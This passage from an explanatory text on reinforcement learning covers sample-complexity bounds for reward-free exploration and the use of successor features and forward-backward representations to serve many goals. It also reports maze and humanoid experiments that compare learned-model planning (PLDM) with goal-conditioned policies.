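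Information about the world can be recoverable from a system's actions even if the system only looks them up in a table. For the storeroom door, the robot could store its first action for each k from 0 to 10: b for the first seven values and a for the last four. A reader could work out from this table that a push succeeds about 70% of the time, but the robot only looks up an entry, and the number 0.7 appears nowhere. Wentworth's regulator could likewise handle the lift tickets with a list of twelve answers, one for each combination of the four summaries and three prices. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) warns that debates about whether reasoning requires a world model similarly confuse the information a system has with the computation it carries out.

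An agent that can take any goal can't rely on a table. With 20 states and 5 actions, 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets of state-action pairs could serve as a target, even before any are combined into sequences. The agent therefore has to compute its action from the description of the goal, but it might still use a direct rule. For the either-or goals, it could store 0.7 and start with action a whenever k is at least 0.7 times the number of attempts, without predicting the result of either option. Other goals may have no such shortcut, as the 3-SAT planning domains suggest, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

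It doesn't require compact storage either, since the policy could be a table billions of times larger than the map. It does set a minimum, though. When actions have certain results, the extraction procedure is a fixed program that turns the policy into an exact map, so

C(map) ≤ C(policy) + L(extraction) + c,

where C is again the length of the shortest program. If a city's map can't be squeezed below 198,500 bits and the extraction program takes 10,000, then any policy that is competent at these goals needs about 188,500 bits or more. A map with a search program of 10,000 bits takes 208,500. For an agent this flexible, a shared model with search is therefore close to the smallest design there is, and no clever set of heuristics can be much smaller. The comparison leaves out running time, and it gives training no particular reason to find the smallest design.

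## Reward-free exploration: the data needed to prepare for any goal

An agent that can handle enough deep goals must know its environment's transition probabilities, and in most environments it can learn them only by acting. So a world model requires a fixed amount of experience as well as a fixed number of bits, regardless of how many goals it serves. For the delivery robot, the question is how long it must explore the building before it can plan well for errands nobody has thought of yet.

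*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as a problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes of H steps each and records what happens, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 per step, and must use its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The same records must work for every later reward function, including one that an adversary designs to exploit gaps in the records.

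### Exploring without a reward

The method of Jin and colleagues has four steps. First, the robot learns how to get to each state at each step of an episode. For example, to learn to be in the canteen at step 12, it sets a reward of 1 for being there at that step and 0 for everything else, then trains on that reward with an existing algorithm called EULER. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to put the robot in the canteen at step 12. On arrival, the robot picks an action at random, so that it tries all of them over many visits.

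Second, it repeatedly chooses one of these policies at random, follows it for an episode and records the transitions. Third, it estimates the transition probabilities by counting outcomes in the records. If it pushed the storeroom door 200 times and the door opened 140 times, the estimated probability of the door opening is 0.7. Fourth, once it is given a reward function, it runs a planning algorithm on the estimated transitions. Value iteration, for example, starts at the last step of the episode and works backwards, finding for each state the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later reward.

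Some states are so hard to reach that the robot will never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it then with at least a probability δ, which they set to ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states. The robot can ignore the others. An episode is worth at most H points, and there are at most S × H combinations of state and step, so everything that happens after reaching an insignificant state contributes at most

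S × H × δ × H = ε/2

to the expected total of any policy. With 1,000 states, 20 steps and an error of one point, the threshold is one in 800,000. A room behind a door that opens less often than that could hold the largest possible reward and still make almost no difference to the best plan.

If any policy reaches a significant state and takes a particular action there with probability p, that state-action pair appears in the recorded data with probability at least p/(2SAH), where A is the number of actions.

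### A thousand goals to break even

An agent that knows its one reward function from the start needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that order. Jin and colleagues proved that on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every possible reward. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020) reduced this to S²AH³/ε² in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*. Ridel and Cohen (2026) then proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Preparing for every reward therefore takes about S times as much data as learning one goal.

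These rates apply when the effects of actions can change between steps of an episode. If the effects stay the same, as in most buildings, both rates shrink by a factor of H and their ratio is still S.

In a building with 1,000 states, if learning one known goal takes one unit of data, learning K goals separately takes K units, while preparing for every goal takes about 1,000. Shared exploration therefore saves data only above roughly 1,000 goals. For storage, the threshold was 28 destinations on a road map with ten times as many states.

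The break-even figure of 1,000 goals is rough. Ménard and colleagues' bounds are SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε² episodes for one known reward and SAH³(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² for all rewards, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure. If δ is 1% and the two bounds have equal constants, the ratio is (4.6 + 1,000)/4.6, so break-even falls to about 218 goals.

### Rewards fixed before the robot explores

Few agents have to prepare for every possible reward function. A robot that only has to reach particular states at particular steps has S × H goals, or 20,000 in this example, and its makers can list them all beforehand. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed that the data needed for N such goals grows only with the logarithm of N. Their bound has H⁵ where the best bounds have H³. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*,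 Li, Yan and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) removed the extra H². If the number of reward functions is at most polynomial in S, A and H, and nobody uses the data to choose them, one exploration phase of order SAH³/ε² is enough for all of them once ε is small enough. A single known reward needs data of the same order, so sharing one exploration phase takes less data than exploring separately once there are more than a few goals.

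| What the data must support | Order of episodes | Units of data |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| K known rewards, learned separately | KSAH³/ε² | K |
| Polynomially many rewards, fixed independently of the data, at small ε | SAH³/ε² | about 1 |
| Any reward, even one chosen after seeing the data | S²AH³/ε² | S |

A robot needs more data if the rewards are chosen after it explores, and a single action is enough to show why. Suppose the action sends the robot to one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely, and the robot has tried it 1,000 times. If someone had chosen 500 rooms to reward before those trials, the robot's estimate of its chance of a reward would typically be within about 0.016 of the true value, 0.5. But the robot will have missed about 368 of the rooms. An adversary who sees its records can put a reward of 1 in every room it has visited and 0 in the rest. The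 robot then estimates its chance of a reward at 100%, when the true chance is about 63%. If another action guarantees 0.8 points, the robot turns it down and loses 0.17 points on average.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on errors in averages, shows how the number of possible rewards enters. To estimate the expected value of this action within t for N fixed rewards at once, with failure probability δ, it is enough to make

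ln(2N/δ) / (2t²)

trials. For an error of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 1,060 trials for one reward and 2,440 for a thousand. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to reward some rooms and not others, and covering all of them takes about 139,700. The logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, which is where the extra factor comes from. Jin and colleagues base their lower bound on a similar action with nearly equal chances of reaching many states, and they need exponentially many reward functions to force the extra cost. An adversary may use only one reward function in the end, but the data has to protect against all the ones it could have chosen.

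The algorithm of Li and colleagues matches the best possible order for one goal when ε is small, even though it does not concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward. This casts some doubt on a common explanation of the gap, given by Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, that knowing the reward helps because the learner can concentrate on those transitions. The extra S comes from protecting against rewards that depend on the data.

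Engineers who adjust a reward after watching the resulting policy also make the reward depend on the data. Jin and colleagues give this trial and error as a reason for reward-free exploration. The guarantee that needs less data doesn't formally cover such adjustments, although an engineer who makes only a few is far from a worst-case adversary.

### How small the error has to be

The result of Li and colleagues applies only when ε is extremely small. Their algorithm must first learn enough about the building to plan its exploration, which takes on the order of S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε episodes according to the comparison by Ridel and Cohen. This preliminary work becomes negligible only when ε is below about 1/(S³A³H³). For 1,000 states, four actions and 20 steps, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ points out of a possible 20, which is far stricter than any delivery robot needs.

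Ridel and Cohen reduced the preliminary work to S²AH⁴/ε. Instead of training a separate policy for every target, they run a single learning algorithm on rewards that shrink as the robot revisits the same places. Dividing their total by the data for one known reward gives a break-even number of about

1 + S × H × ε.

For the same building, this is 201 goals at an error of 0.01 points, 21 at 0.001 and two at 0.00005. At an error of a whole point it would be 20,001, so preparing for every reward at 1,000 units is the better choice. The older bound of Zhang and colleagues is better still, at H² = 400 units, if we ignore its logarithms.

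The break-even number that researchers have proved for realistic accuracy is in the hundreds, and it approaches one only for extremely small errors. The true number may be much lower. Ridel and Cohen note that at low accuracy their algorithm still requires more data than anyone has proved necessary.

### What the episode counts leave out

All these bounds describe the worst environment of a given size. For the example building, SAH³/ε² comes to 32 million episodes at an error of one point, before the constants and logarithms it omits. If an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and the robot knows this, it can learn the exact model by trying each of the 4,000 combinations of state and action once. To be sure of the shortest route to even one room, it may have to try nearly all of them, because any untried door could be a shortcut. In that case, a shared model needs less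 data than learning each goal separately as soon as there is a second goal.

The counts also leave out computation. For each new reward, value iteration on the estimated model combines S²AH probabilities and values, or 80 million in this example. The result is a complete policy, which the robot can store and follow without further search. But the robot's makers have to repeat the calculation for every goal, so the computation grows with K even when the amount of data does not.

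Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, UCBZero, shares data between goals without a world model, as hindsight experience replay does. While exploring, it keeps a table of scores that are high for actions leading to places it has seldom visited. Later, it replays the recorded episodes once for each task, adding that task's rewards and updating an ordinary table of action values. It never estimates transition probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues prove that its records would suffice to estimate them.

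In their setting, the data needed also grows with the number of tasks, N. The agent receives only sampled rewards for the recorded transitions, as when a shop has a log of customers' clicks but no formula for what they like. At each step, it has to estimate about SA average rewards for each task, plus S²A transition probabilities that all the tasks share. With more than S tasks, there are more unknown rewards than unknown transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that the logarithmic growth with N is unavoidable here, so no finite amount of exploration can prepare an agent for unlimited tasks of this kind.

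### Environments too large to count

A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so a bound that grows with the number of states, S, is useless to it. Theorists replace S with a measure of the problem's structure. In a *linear* decision process, each combination of state and action has a known list of d features, and weighted sums of these features give both the transition probabilities and the rewards. Wang, Du and colleagues showed in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) that d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for any reward of this form, however many states there are.

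Wang and colleagues also proved that reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes under a weaker assumption, that the features can express the optimal value of every action but not necessarily the transitions. This holds even when every action has a deterministic result, a setting in which a polynomial number of episodes is enough if a single reward is known during exploration. They conclude that the features may have to encode information about the model. UCBZero works without an explicit model in a small environment, but in a large one, features that can express optimal values may not be enough to prepare efficiently for unknown goals.

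Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced the data needed in linear environments to d²H⁵/ε² and proved that even one known reward can require d²H²/ε². Both bounds grow with the square of the number of features, d, so preparing for all goals scales no worse with d than preparing for one. One reason is that a single goal already requires a lot of data in the worst case, since the agent may have to explore every direction in feature space to achieve it. The adversary probably also has fewer rewards to choose from, because each must be a weighted sum of the same d features. However, the two bounds still differ by a factor of H³, or 8,000 for 20 steps, so they don't determine the break-even number.

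*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the linear assumption by using kernel methods, which predict the result of an untried action from similar ones. For a common family of kernels, the number of episodes grows as (1/ε)^(2 + m/ν), where m is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and action, and ν measures how smoothly the transitions vary. With m = 4, halving the error takes eight times as much data when ν = 4 and 64 times as much when ν = 1. This dependence on ε matches a known lower bound for one-step problems, so no algorithm can improve on it in general. If the agent can start from any state, as in some games and simulators, the paper's bound falls by a factor of H.

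A group of robots can also divide up the exploration. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) gives an algorithm that, with a large enough but still polynomial number of robots, learns the transitions in H rounds of learning, where H is the number of steps in the task. In the paper's hardest example, A3C, a well-known parallel training method, needs 2^H rounds before it reaches any reward, or about a million rounds for 20 steps. Adding robots reduces the number of rounds, but each robot still has to collect data.

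None of these guarantees applies automatically to a neural network. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such bounds, describes reward-free exploration as an upfront effort spread over later tasks, but warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary network features can give false confidence. The survey recommends fitting value functions to data from random actions and checking whether the errors on fresh data grow with episode length. If they do, the features are not good enough for the linear guarantee.

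## Successor features and forward-backward representations: serving many goals without search

After reward-free exploration, the delivery robot still has to run value iteration for every new errand. Successor features and forward-backward representations move nearly all of that work into training. The robot learns one set of long-range predictions, and each new errand then takes little more than multiplication and addition. These methods are the strongest alternative to a world model with search because they also use one round of training for many goals.

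### Counting future visits

In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed describing a state by the states that tend to follow it. For a given policy, the *successor representation* of a state is the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a corridor joins a canteen on the left, a lobby in the middle and a storeroom on the right. At every step the robot moves left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Let γ be 0.5. If the robot starts in the lobby, goes left once and then always goes right, it is in the canteen after the first step, which counts 1, and back in the lobby after the second, which counts 0.5. From then on it is in the storeroom, which counts 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Each triple in the table gives these totals for the canteen,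 lobby and storeroom, in that order.

| Room and first move | Always right afterwards | Always left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen, left | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Canteen, right | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Lobby, left | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Lobby, right | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| Storeroom, left | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Storeroom, right | 0, 0, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

A toner errand gives one point for every step in the storeroom, so its rewards are (0, 0, 1). A lunch errand gives one point for every step in the canteen, so its rewards are (1, 0, 0). To value an action, the robot multiplies each room's visits by its reward and adds up the results, which is a dot product. Suppose it has stored only the "always right" column. From the lobby, moving left is worth 0.5 points and moving right is worth 2 on the toner errand, while left is worth 1 and right 0 on the lunch errand. The robot picks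 the correct move for both, although it learned the table without the lunch rewards.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of states with d numerical features φ. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ · w, the value of an action under a policy is

Q = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ · w.

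The *successor features* ψ are the expected discounted sums of the features. They depend on the building and the policy, while the errand appears only in the weights w.

A few well-chosen features can cover many goals. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) give the example of a ring of rooms, where the sine and cosine of each room's angle are enough to find an optimal route to any room. On a two-dimensional grid, four such features cover every destination. Both environments are very regular, like the grid city where a short rule made the map unnecessary.

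### Choosing among stored policies

The "always right" column is less useful when the lunch errand starts in the storeroom. The robot has to go left twice, but the column's scores are calculated as if it always goes right after its first move, so left and right both score 0. Successor features of a single policy can improve on that policy by only one move at a time.

In *generalized policy improvement*, the robot computes each action's value under each of several stored policies, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. With both columns stored, going left from the storeroom scores 1 for lunch and going right scores 0.5, so the robot correctly goes left.

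The combined policy can also do better than any of the stored policies. Suppose a third errand rewards every step in the lobby. Starting from the canteen, each stored policy passes through the lobby at most once, so it earns at most 1 point. The combined policy keeps stepping into the lobby and out again, which earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33 points. This is the highest possible total, because every move from the lobby leads out of it.

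Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the combined policy is never worse than any stored one. They also limited the loss compared with the best policy for the new goal. If the stored policies are optimal for their own goals, the loss is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε),

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector, the distance runs from the new weights to the nearest stored ones, and ε is the error in the values. An errand that pays 1 in the canteen and 0.1 in the lobby is 0.1 away from the lunch errand, so the robot loses at most 0.4 points. For the lobby errand the limit is 5.7 points, more than any policy could earn, although the combined policy is in fact perfect. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) later gave guarantees for rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

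Barreto and colleagues tested an agent that collected objects in four rooms while the value of each type of object changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and that method's return was roughly double that of ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four targets also improved on eight it had never practised. But the researchers had given the arm features that measured the distance to all 12 targets, so the new goals were already easy to express.

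### Forward and backward representations

A library of policies can bring back part of the per-goal cost, because an unusual errand may need another stored policy. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, instead trained a continuous family of policies, one for every vector z of d numbers. Their *forward-backward representation* consists of two learned functions. The forward function F takes a state, an action and z, and the backward function B takes a state that the agent might visit later. (B can also take the later action, which is left out here.) Training makes their dot product satisfy

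expected discounted visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′),

for an agent that starts with action a in state s and then follows policy z. Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which state s′ appears.

Given a reward function r, the agent computes z as the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the recorded states. In each state, it then takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

This works because an action's value is the sum of expected visits times rewards, and with the approximation above that sum becomes F(s, a, z) · z. Policy z therefore always takes the action with the highest value under policy z itself. A policy is optimal if no change to a single action can improve it, so if the approximation is exact, policy z is optimal for the new reward.

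In the corridor, one exact solution amounts to using the three rewards as z. F then returns the "always left" column for the lunch errand and "always right" for the toner errand. The planning happens during training, which has to find a policy for every z and predictions that match that policy. Training needs no rewards. The algorithm draws a recorded transition, a random z and an unrelated recorded state, then adjusts F and B so that the prediction from the transition's first state matches the discounted prediction from its next state, plus any immediate visit.

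When the goal is a destination, z is B of that destination, so the robot doesn't need to average. To keep away from the floor polisher, it subtracts a multiple of B for the polisher's position from z. To reach the nearer of two printers, it adds their B vectors. Touati and Ollivier tested goals like these in mazes and in the video game Ms. Pacman, and the agent succeeded without further training.

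### Fixed cost, per-goal cost and search

F and B need a fixed amount of data, training and storage, however many goals they serve. Each goal adds one vector z and the computation needed to find it. Touati and colleagues used 50 numbers per vector in most environments and specified most tasks with 10,000 reward samples.

This design needs more storage than a map. Suppose the city of 10,000 junctions uses 50 eight-bit numbers for each vector, and F describes a single fixed policy. A table for F, with one vector for each of the 40,000 combinations of junction and turn, takes 16 million bits, and B takes another 4 million. Together they take as much storage as separate tables of turns for about 1,000 destinations, whereas the map with search takes as much as tables for 28. The design also improves the fixed policy by only one turn at a time, and it assumes that 50 features are enough. An F that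 covers every z must represent far more. Touati and colleagues note that these methods summarise the long-term future under many policies, while a world model only has to predict single steps.

These methods reduce run-time computation because the agent never has to follow a chain of predicted states. It may still compare alternatives. At a junction with four roads, for example, it computes four dot products and picks the largest. Strictly speaking, this is a one-step search, with all the looking ahead done in training. Barreto and colleagues likewise compare generalized policy improvement to a kind of planning over longer stretches of behaviour. A robot with continuous joint movements can't list its actions, so Touati and colleagues trained a policy network that takes the state and z and outputs an action directly. This agent serves many goals without comparing any alternatives at run time.

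### What a short vector leaves out

With successor features, a poor choice of features can rule out most goals. In a maze, for example, weighted sums of the position (x, y) can only reward going further in some direction. They cannot express "go to this spot and stop", even though (x, y) seems to describe the state well. Touati and colleagues found that successor features built on (x, y) could not solve such tasks.

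Forward-backward training learns its own features, but z still has only d numbers, and the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Touati and Ollivier found that fine details of the reward are lost first. In a small maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. In Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen, about 100 numbers were enough.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that d must be at least the number of state-action pairs for the representation to be exact. That number is 40,000 for the city and infinite for a continuous environment. With any smaller d, the error in the optimal values is arbitrarily large for some reward function.

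That is a worst case, and typical goals may be much easier. In physical systems a state changes little in one step, so a low-rank approximation of single transitions is poor. Touati and colleagues argue that over longer periods many of the differences between starting points fade, and a few features can capture most of what remains. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) separates two sources of error. The first is the minimum error for a given dimension d, which equals the largest singular value that a d-dimensional approximation has to omit. The second is any further error from training.

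Many systems choose z by fitting the reward with least squares, which can also lose information. If only 1% of states carry a reward of 1 and the rest carry 0, predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of 0.01 but ignores the goal. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between high- and low-reward states. This improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with negligible extra computation per goal. With forward-backward representations, it raised success from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze setting but lowered it from 51.5% to 45.7% in another.

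Some goals are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a small example in which the best policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and an exact forward-backward representation may fail to return that policy.

### Benchmark results

Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks, in a maze and with three simulated bodies that walk or run. Each method learned one shared representation per environment from recorded transitions without rewards, then used it for all the tasks there. The baseline was TD3, a standard model-free algorithm, trained separately for each task on the same data with rewards added. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and the best version of successor features reached 74%.

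Zheng and colleagues reported less favourable results in 2026. They reimplemented seven methods and tested them on ten groups of tasks. Forward-backward representations succeeded in 2% of attempts at moving a single cube with a robot arm, compared with 30% for the best method. The training may be part of the problem, because F and the policies depend on each other. Even in a world of three states and three actions, the method had not converged to a correct solution after 100,000 training steps.

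Zheng and colleagues removed the loop by learning F and B for the fixed policy that produced the data, then improving on that policy once. This converged in the three-state world, although its target was easier. On the benchmarks it did 24% better on average than the original method, with most of the gain in two groups of tasks. A single improvement can still fail when the goal needs several changes of direction, as with lunch from the storeroom. The better benchmark results suggest that unstable training currently hurts the full method more than its extra flexibility helps.

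### A humanoid with 45 reward functions

The largest test of the idea against planning uses a simulated humanoid with 23 powered joints. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained a forward-backward model called Meta Motivo, with a penalty that kept its movements close to those in about 29 hours of human motion capture. They then tested it without retraining on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach, and recorded motions to copy.

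On the reward tasks, Meta Motivo reached 61% of the score of TD3 agents trained from scratch for each one. Averaged over all three kinds of task, it reached 73.4% of the score of the best specialised methods. Every online method trained for 30 million steps, so 45 separate TD3 agents would need 1.35 billion. The shared model takes as many training steps as a single TD3 agent, so if 61% is good enough, it needs fewer steps than separate agents from the second goal on. Human judges found that the two methods solved the reward tasks about equally often, and they rated Meta Motivo's movements as more natural in 83% of comparisons.

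Planning with the true simulator scored 17.8% higher than Meta Motivo on the reward tasks, but took at least 30 minutes for an episode of 300 steps. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including ten to compute z. With z already computed, repeating the same task would take only two seconds, which increases the gap in time from about 150-fold to 900-fold. A larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, scored 179.9, about the same as the planner's 178.5.

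An agent outside a simulator has to plan with a learned model, and the planners did far worse with one. The same planning algorithm performed so poorly that Tirinzoni and colleagues left it out of their main results. Diffuser, which generates whole trajectories, scored 85.3 and took about five hours per episode. For this body and these goals, shared predictions without search were faster and better than search with the learned models available.

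*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, after training a forward-backward model in simulation with randomized masses and friction. The robot followed motions, reached poses and optimized for given reward functions without retraining. Adapting the method for the real robot lowered its average reward in simulation, from 299 for an idealized version that saw the full state under fixed physics to 222 for the deployable version.

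### Shared predictions with search added

An exact successor table contains a complete world model. In the corridor, the row for going left from the lobby is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting half the row for going right from the canteen leaves (1, 0, 0), so the first move led to the canteen. The same calculation recovers every transition. An agent with this table therefore has the knowledge that Richens and colleagues prove a flexible agent must have, but it doesn't have to use that knowledge to search. Shared predictions about the environment take a fixed amount of resources however many goals they serve, which is a good reason to expect training to produce them. Expecting search as well requires a further reason, such as a shortage of storage or goals that the learned features cannot express.

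Search can also be added after training. When BFM-Zero's first attempt at a pose was unsatisfactory, the researchers sampled other values of z, tried them in the simulator and kept the best. This took only a few episodes. *ABI* (2026) learns one reward-free representation per dataset and uses it to score candidate actions from trained policies. Meta Motivo cannot perform tasks involving navigation or objects, and Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that these might require planning at run time.

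*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) plans over whole policies instead of single actions. Its model predicts where each trained policy would take the agent over various lengths of time, and a planner combines the policies into a sequence. These sequences consistently did better than the individual policies, with the largest gains on long tasks. Search had an advantage there because the tasks were long, and even an agent with a single goal can face a long task.

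## Maze experiments: goal-conditioned policies against planning with a learned model

A common way to serve many goals without planning is to train a goal-conditioned policy. Sobal and colleagues compared such policies to planning with a learned model in simulated rooms and mazes, using the same recorded data to train both. Both designs share one set of weights among all goals, so the experiments test which shared design makes better use of the data, not whether a world model beats separate heuristics.

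### Learning goals from old journeys

Suppose the delivery robot has a log of journeys but no record of their goals. *Relabelling*, as in hindsight experience replay, supplies goals by picking two states from the same journey and treating the later one as the goal for the earlier one. A journey through 91 states contains 4,095 such pairs.

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC), the simplest method, trains a policy to copy whatever action the log records for each pair, detours included. Better methods first learn a *goal-conditioned value function* V(s, g), which estimates how good it is to be in state s when the goal is g. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a version that takes each recorded step from s to s′ and moves V(s, g) towards

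r(s, g) + γV(s′, g),

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the episode ends at the goal, and γ is 0.9. The value is then 1 at the goal, 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away.

The log contains bad moves as well as good ones, so training weights its errors unequally. A squared error counts τ times if the target is above the current estimate and 1 − τ times if it is below. Suppose half the recorded moves from some state lead to a target of 0.9 and the other half to 0.5. With τ = 0.7, the estimate settles at 0.78 instead of the average, 0.7. The policy then learns to copy recorded actions, but each one gets a weight of exp(βA), where

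A = r(s, g) + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g)

measures how much better the action turned out than expected. If β is 3, an action with A = 0.2 counts about 3.3 times as much as one with A = −0.2.

A value function can in principle combine journeys, which researchers call *stitching*. If one journey went from the lobby to the lift and another from the lift to the accounts office, the value of the lift for reaching accounts should raise the value of the lobby. But this can happen only if training includes the lobby paired with the accounts office as its goal, and relabelling within single journeys never produces that pair. Sobal and colleagues suspect that this is why goal-conditioned policies fail at distant goals. Drawing goals from other journeys would supply the missing pairs, but it didn't help in their experiments.

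### How PLDM plans and HILP steers

The planner in the study is PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model). An encoder turns an image of the environment into a list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The predictor forecasts 16 steps ahead during training, which adjusts both networks to bring these forecasts close to the encodings of what actually happened. Training uses no goals or rewards, so the world model has no reward predictor.

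The encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every image the same encoding. To prevent this, one extra term in the training objective keeps the numbers in the encodings varied, and another stops them from duplicating one another. Removing the first term lowered success in the two-room environment from 98% to 13%, and removing the second lowered it to 29%.

To reach a goal, PLDM encodes an image of the current situation and an image of the goal. A sampling method called MPPI then tries 500 candidate action sequences, and the predictor works out where each would lead. The main cost of a sequence is

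Σₜ ‖encoded goal − predicted latent state at step t‖,

the total distance from the goal over all the predicted steps. In some environments PLDM has five predictors and adds a penalty where they disagree, which discourages plans that stray from the data. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, looks at the new image and plans again.

Planning success depends heavily on what the model predicts. When Sobal and colleagues trained the same networks to reconstruct images, planning succeeded 26% of the time, and an adapted version of DreamerV3, a well-known world model, reached 24%. A model can apparently learn to reconstruct images of the rooms without providing a useful measure of distance from the goal.

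HILP, one of the other five methods, does no planning at run time. Like forward-backward representations, it looks ahead during training instead. It learns an encoding in which the distance between two states equals the smallest number of steps between them, and it trains a policy to move in any requested direction through that space. To reach a goal, the agent moves in the direction from its current state's encoding to the goal's.

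### New goals in the same two rooms

The 23 datasets in the study vary in size and quality. Most of the experiments use Two-Rooms, in which a dot must move from one room to a random point in the other within 200 steps. The best dataset contains 3 million transitions from about 30,000 journeys, about 35% of which pass through the door between the rooms. In a harder version, every recorded journey stays in one room, but the test still requires going through the door.

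| Method | What it uses to act | Success with good data | Success with no journeys through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | A policy that copies recorded actions | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL | A policy trained on which goals are reachable from which states | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL | A policy trained on goal-conditioned values | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL | One policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
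| HILP | A policy that follows directions in a learned space | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM | Search with a learned world model | 97.8% | 34.4% |

Planning with a learned model performs about as well as the best goal-conditioned policies when good data is plentiful, but it falls far behind HILP when no trajectory in the data crosses the doorway.

HILP's perfect score there is surprising, because no recorded step joins the two rooms. Its encoder presumably places the images just before and just after the doorway close together, since they are nearly identical. Sobal and colleagues attribute the score to the structure of HILP's latent space but don't test this explanation. PLDM has to predict a step through the doorway, which is absent from its training data, and the penalty for disagreement may steer its plans away from such a step.

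The methods also perform differently when the training journeys are short. The longest trip in Two-Rooms takes about 90 steps, so no 16-step journey contains both ends of it. The goal-conditioned methods failed on data made up of 16-step journeys, while PLDM and HILP did well. A world model only has to learn the effect of each step, which short journeys show as well as long ones.

The same reasoning explains why PLDM and HILP again did better than the goal-conditioned methods on data from completely random movement. An agent that moves at random stays near its starting point. In an environment 64 pixels wide, the two farthest points of a journey are only about 10 pixels apart on average, so relabelling produces almost only nearby goals.

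Results were similar for a simulated four-legged ant with eight controls, which had to walk around a bend to a goal about 200 steps away. PLDM and HILP succeeded every time, while the other methods failed when the training journeys were short. A perfect score over only ten trials per method is limited evidence, but it suggests that planning can handle more complicated movement than sliding a dot.

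PLDM beat HILP when data was scarce. It reached nearly 80% success in Two-Rooms with a few thousand transitions, while HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods. With about 20,000 transitions and ten training runs per method, PLDM's lead over all five other methods was statistically significant. When the training data consisted of 16-step trajectories or random movement, its lead was significant over the four goal-conditioned methods but not over HILP. The paper's October 2025 abstract accordingly describes PLDM's stitching as "comparable to leading model-free methods", whereas an earlier version called it better.

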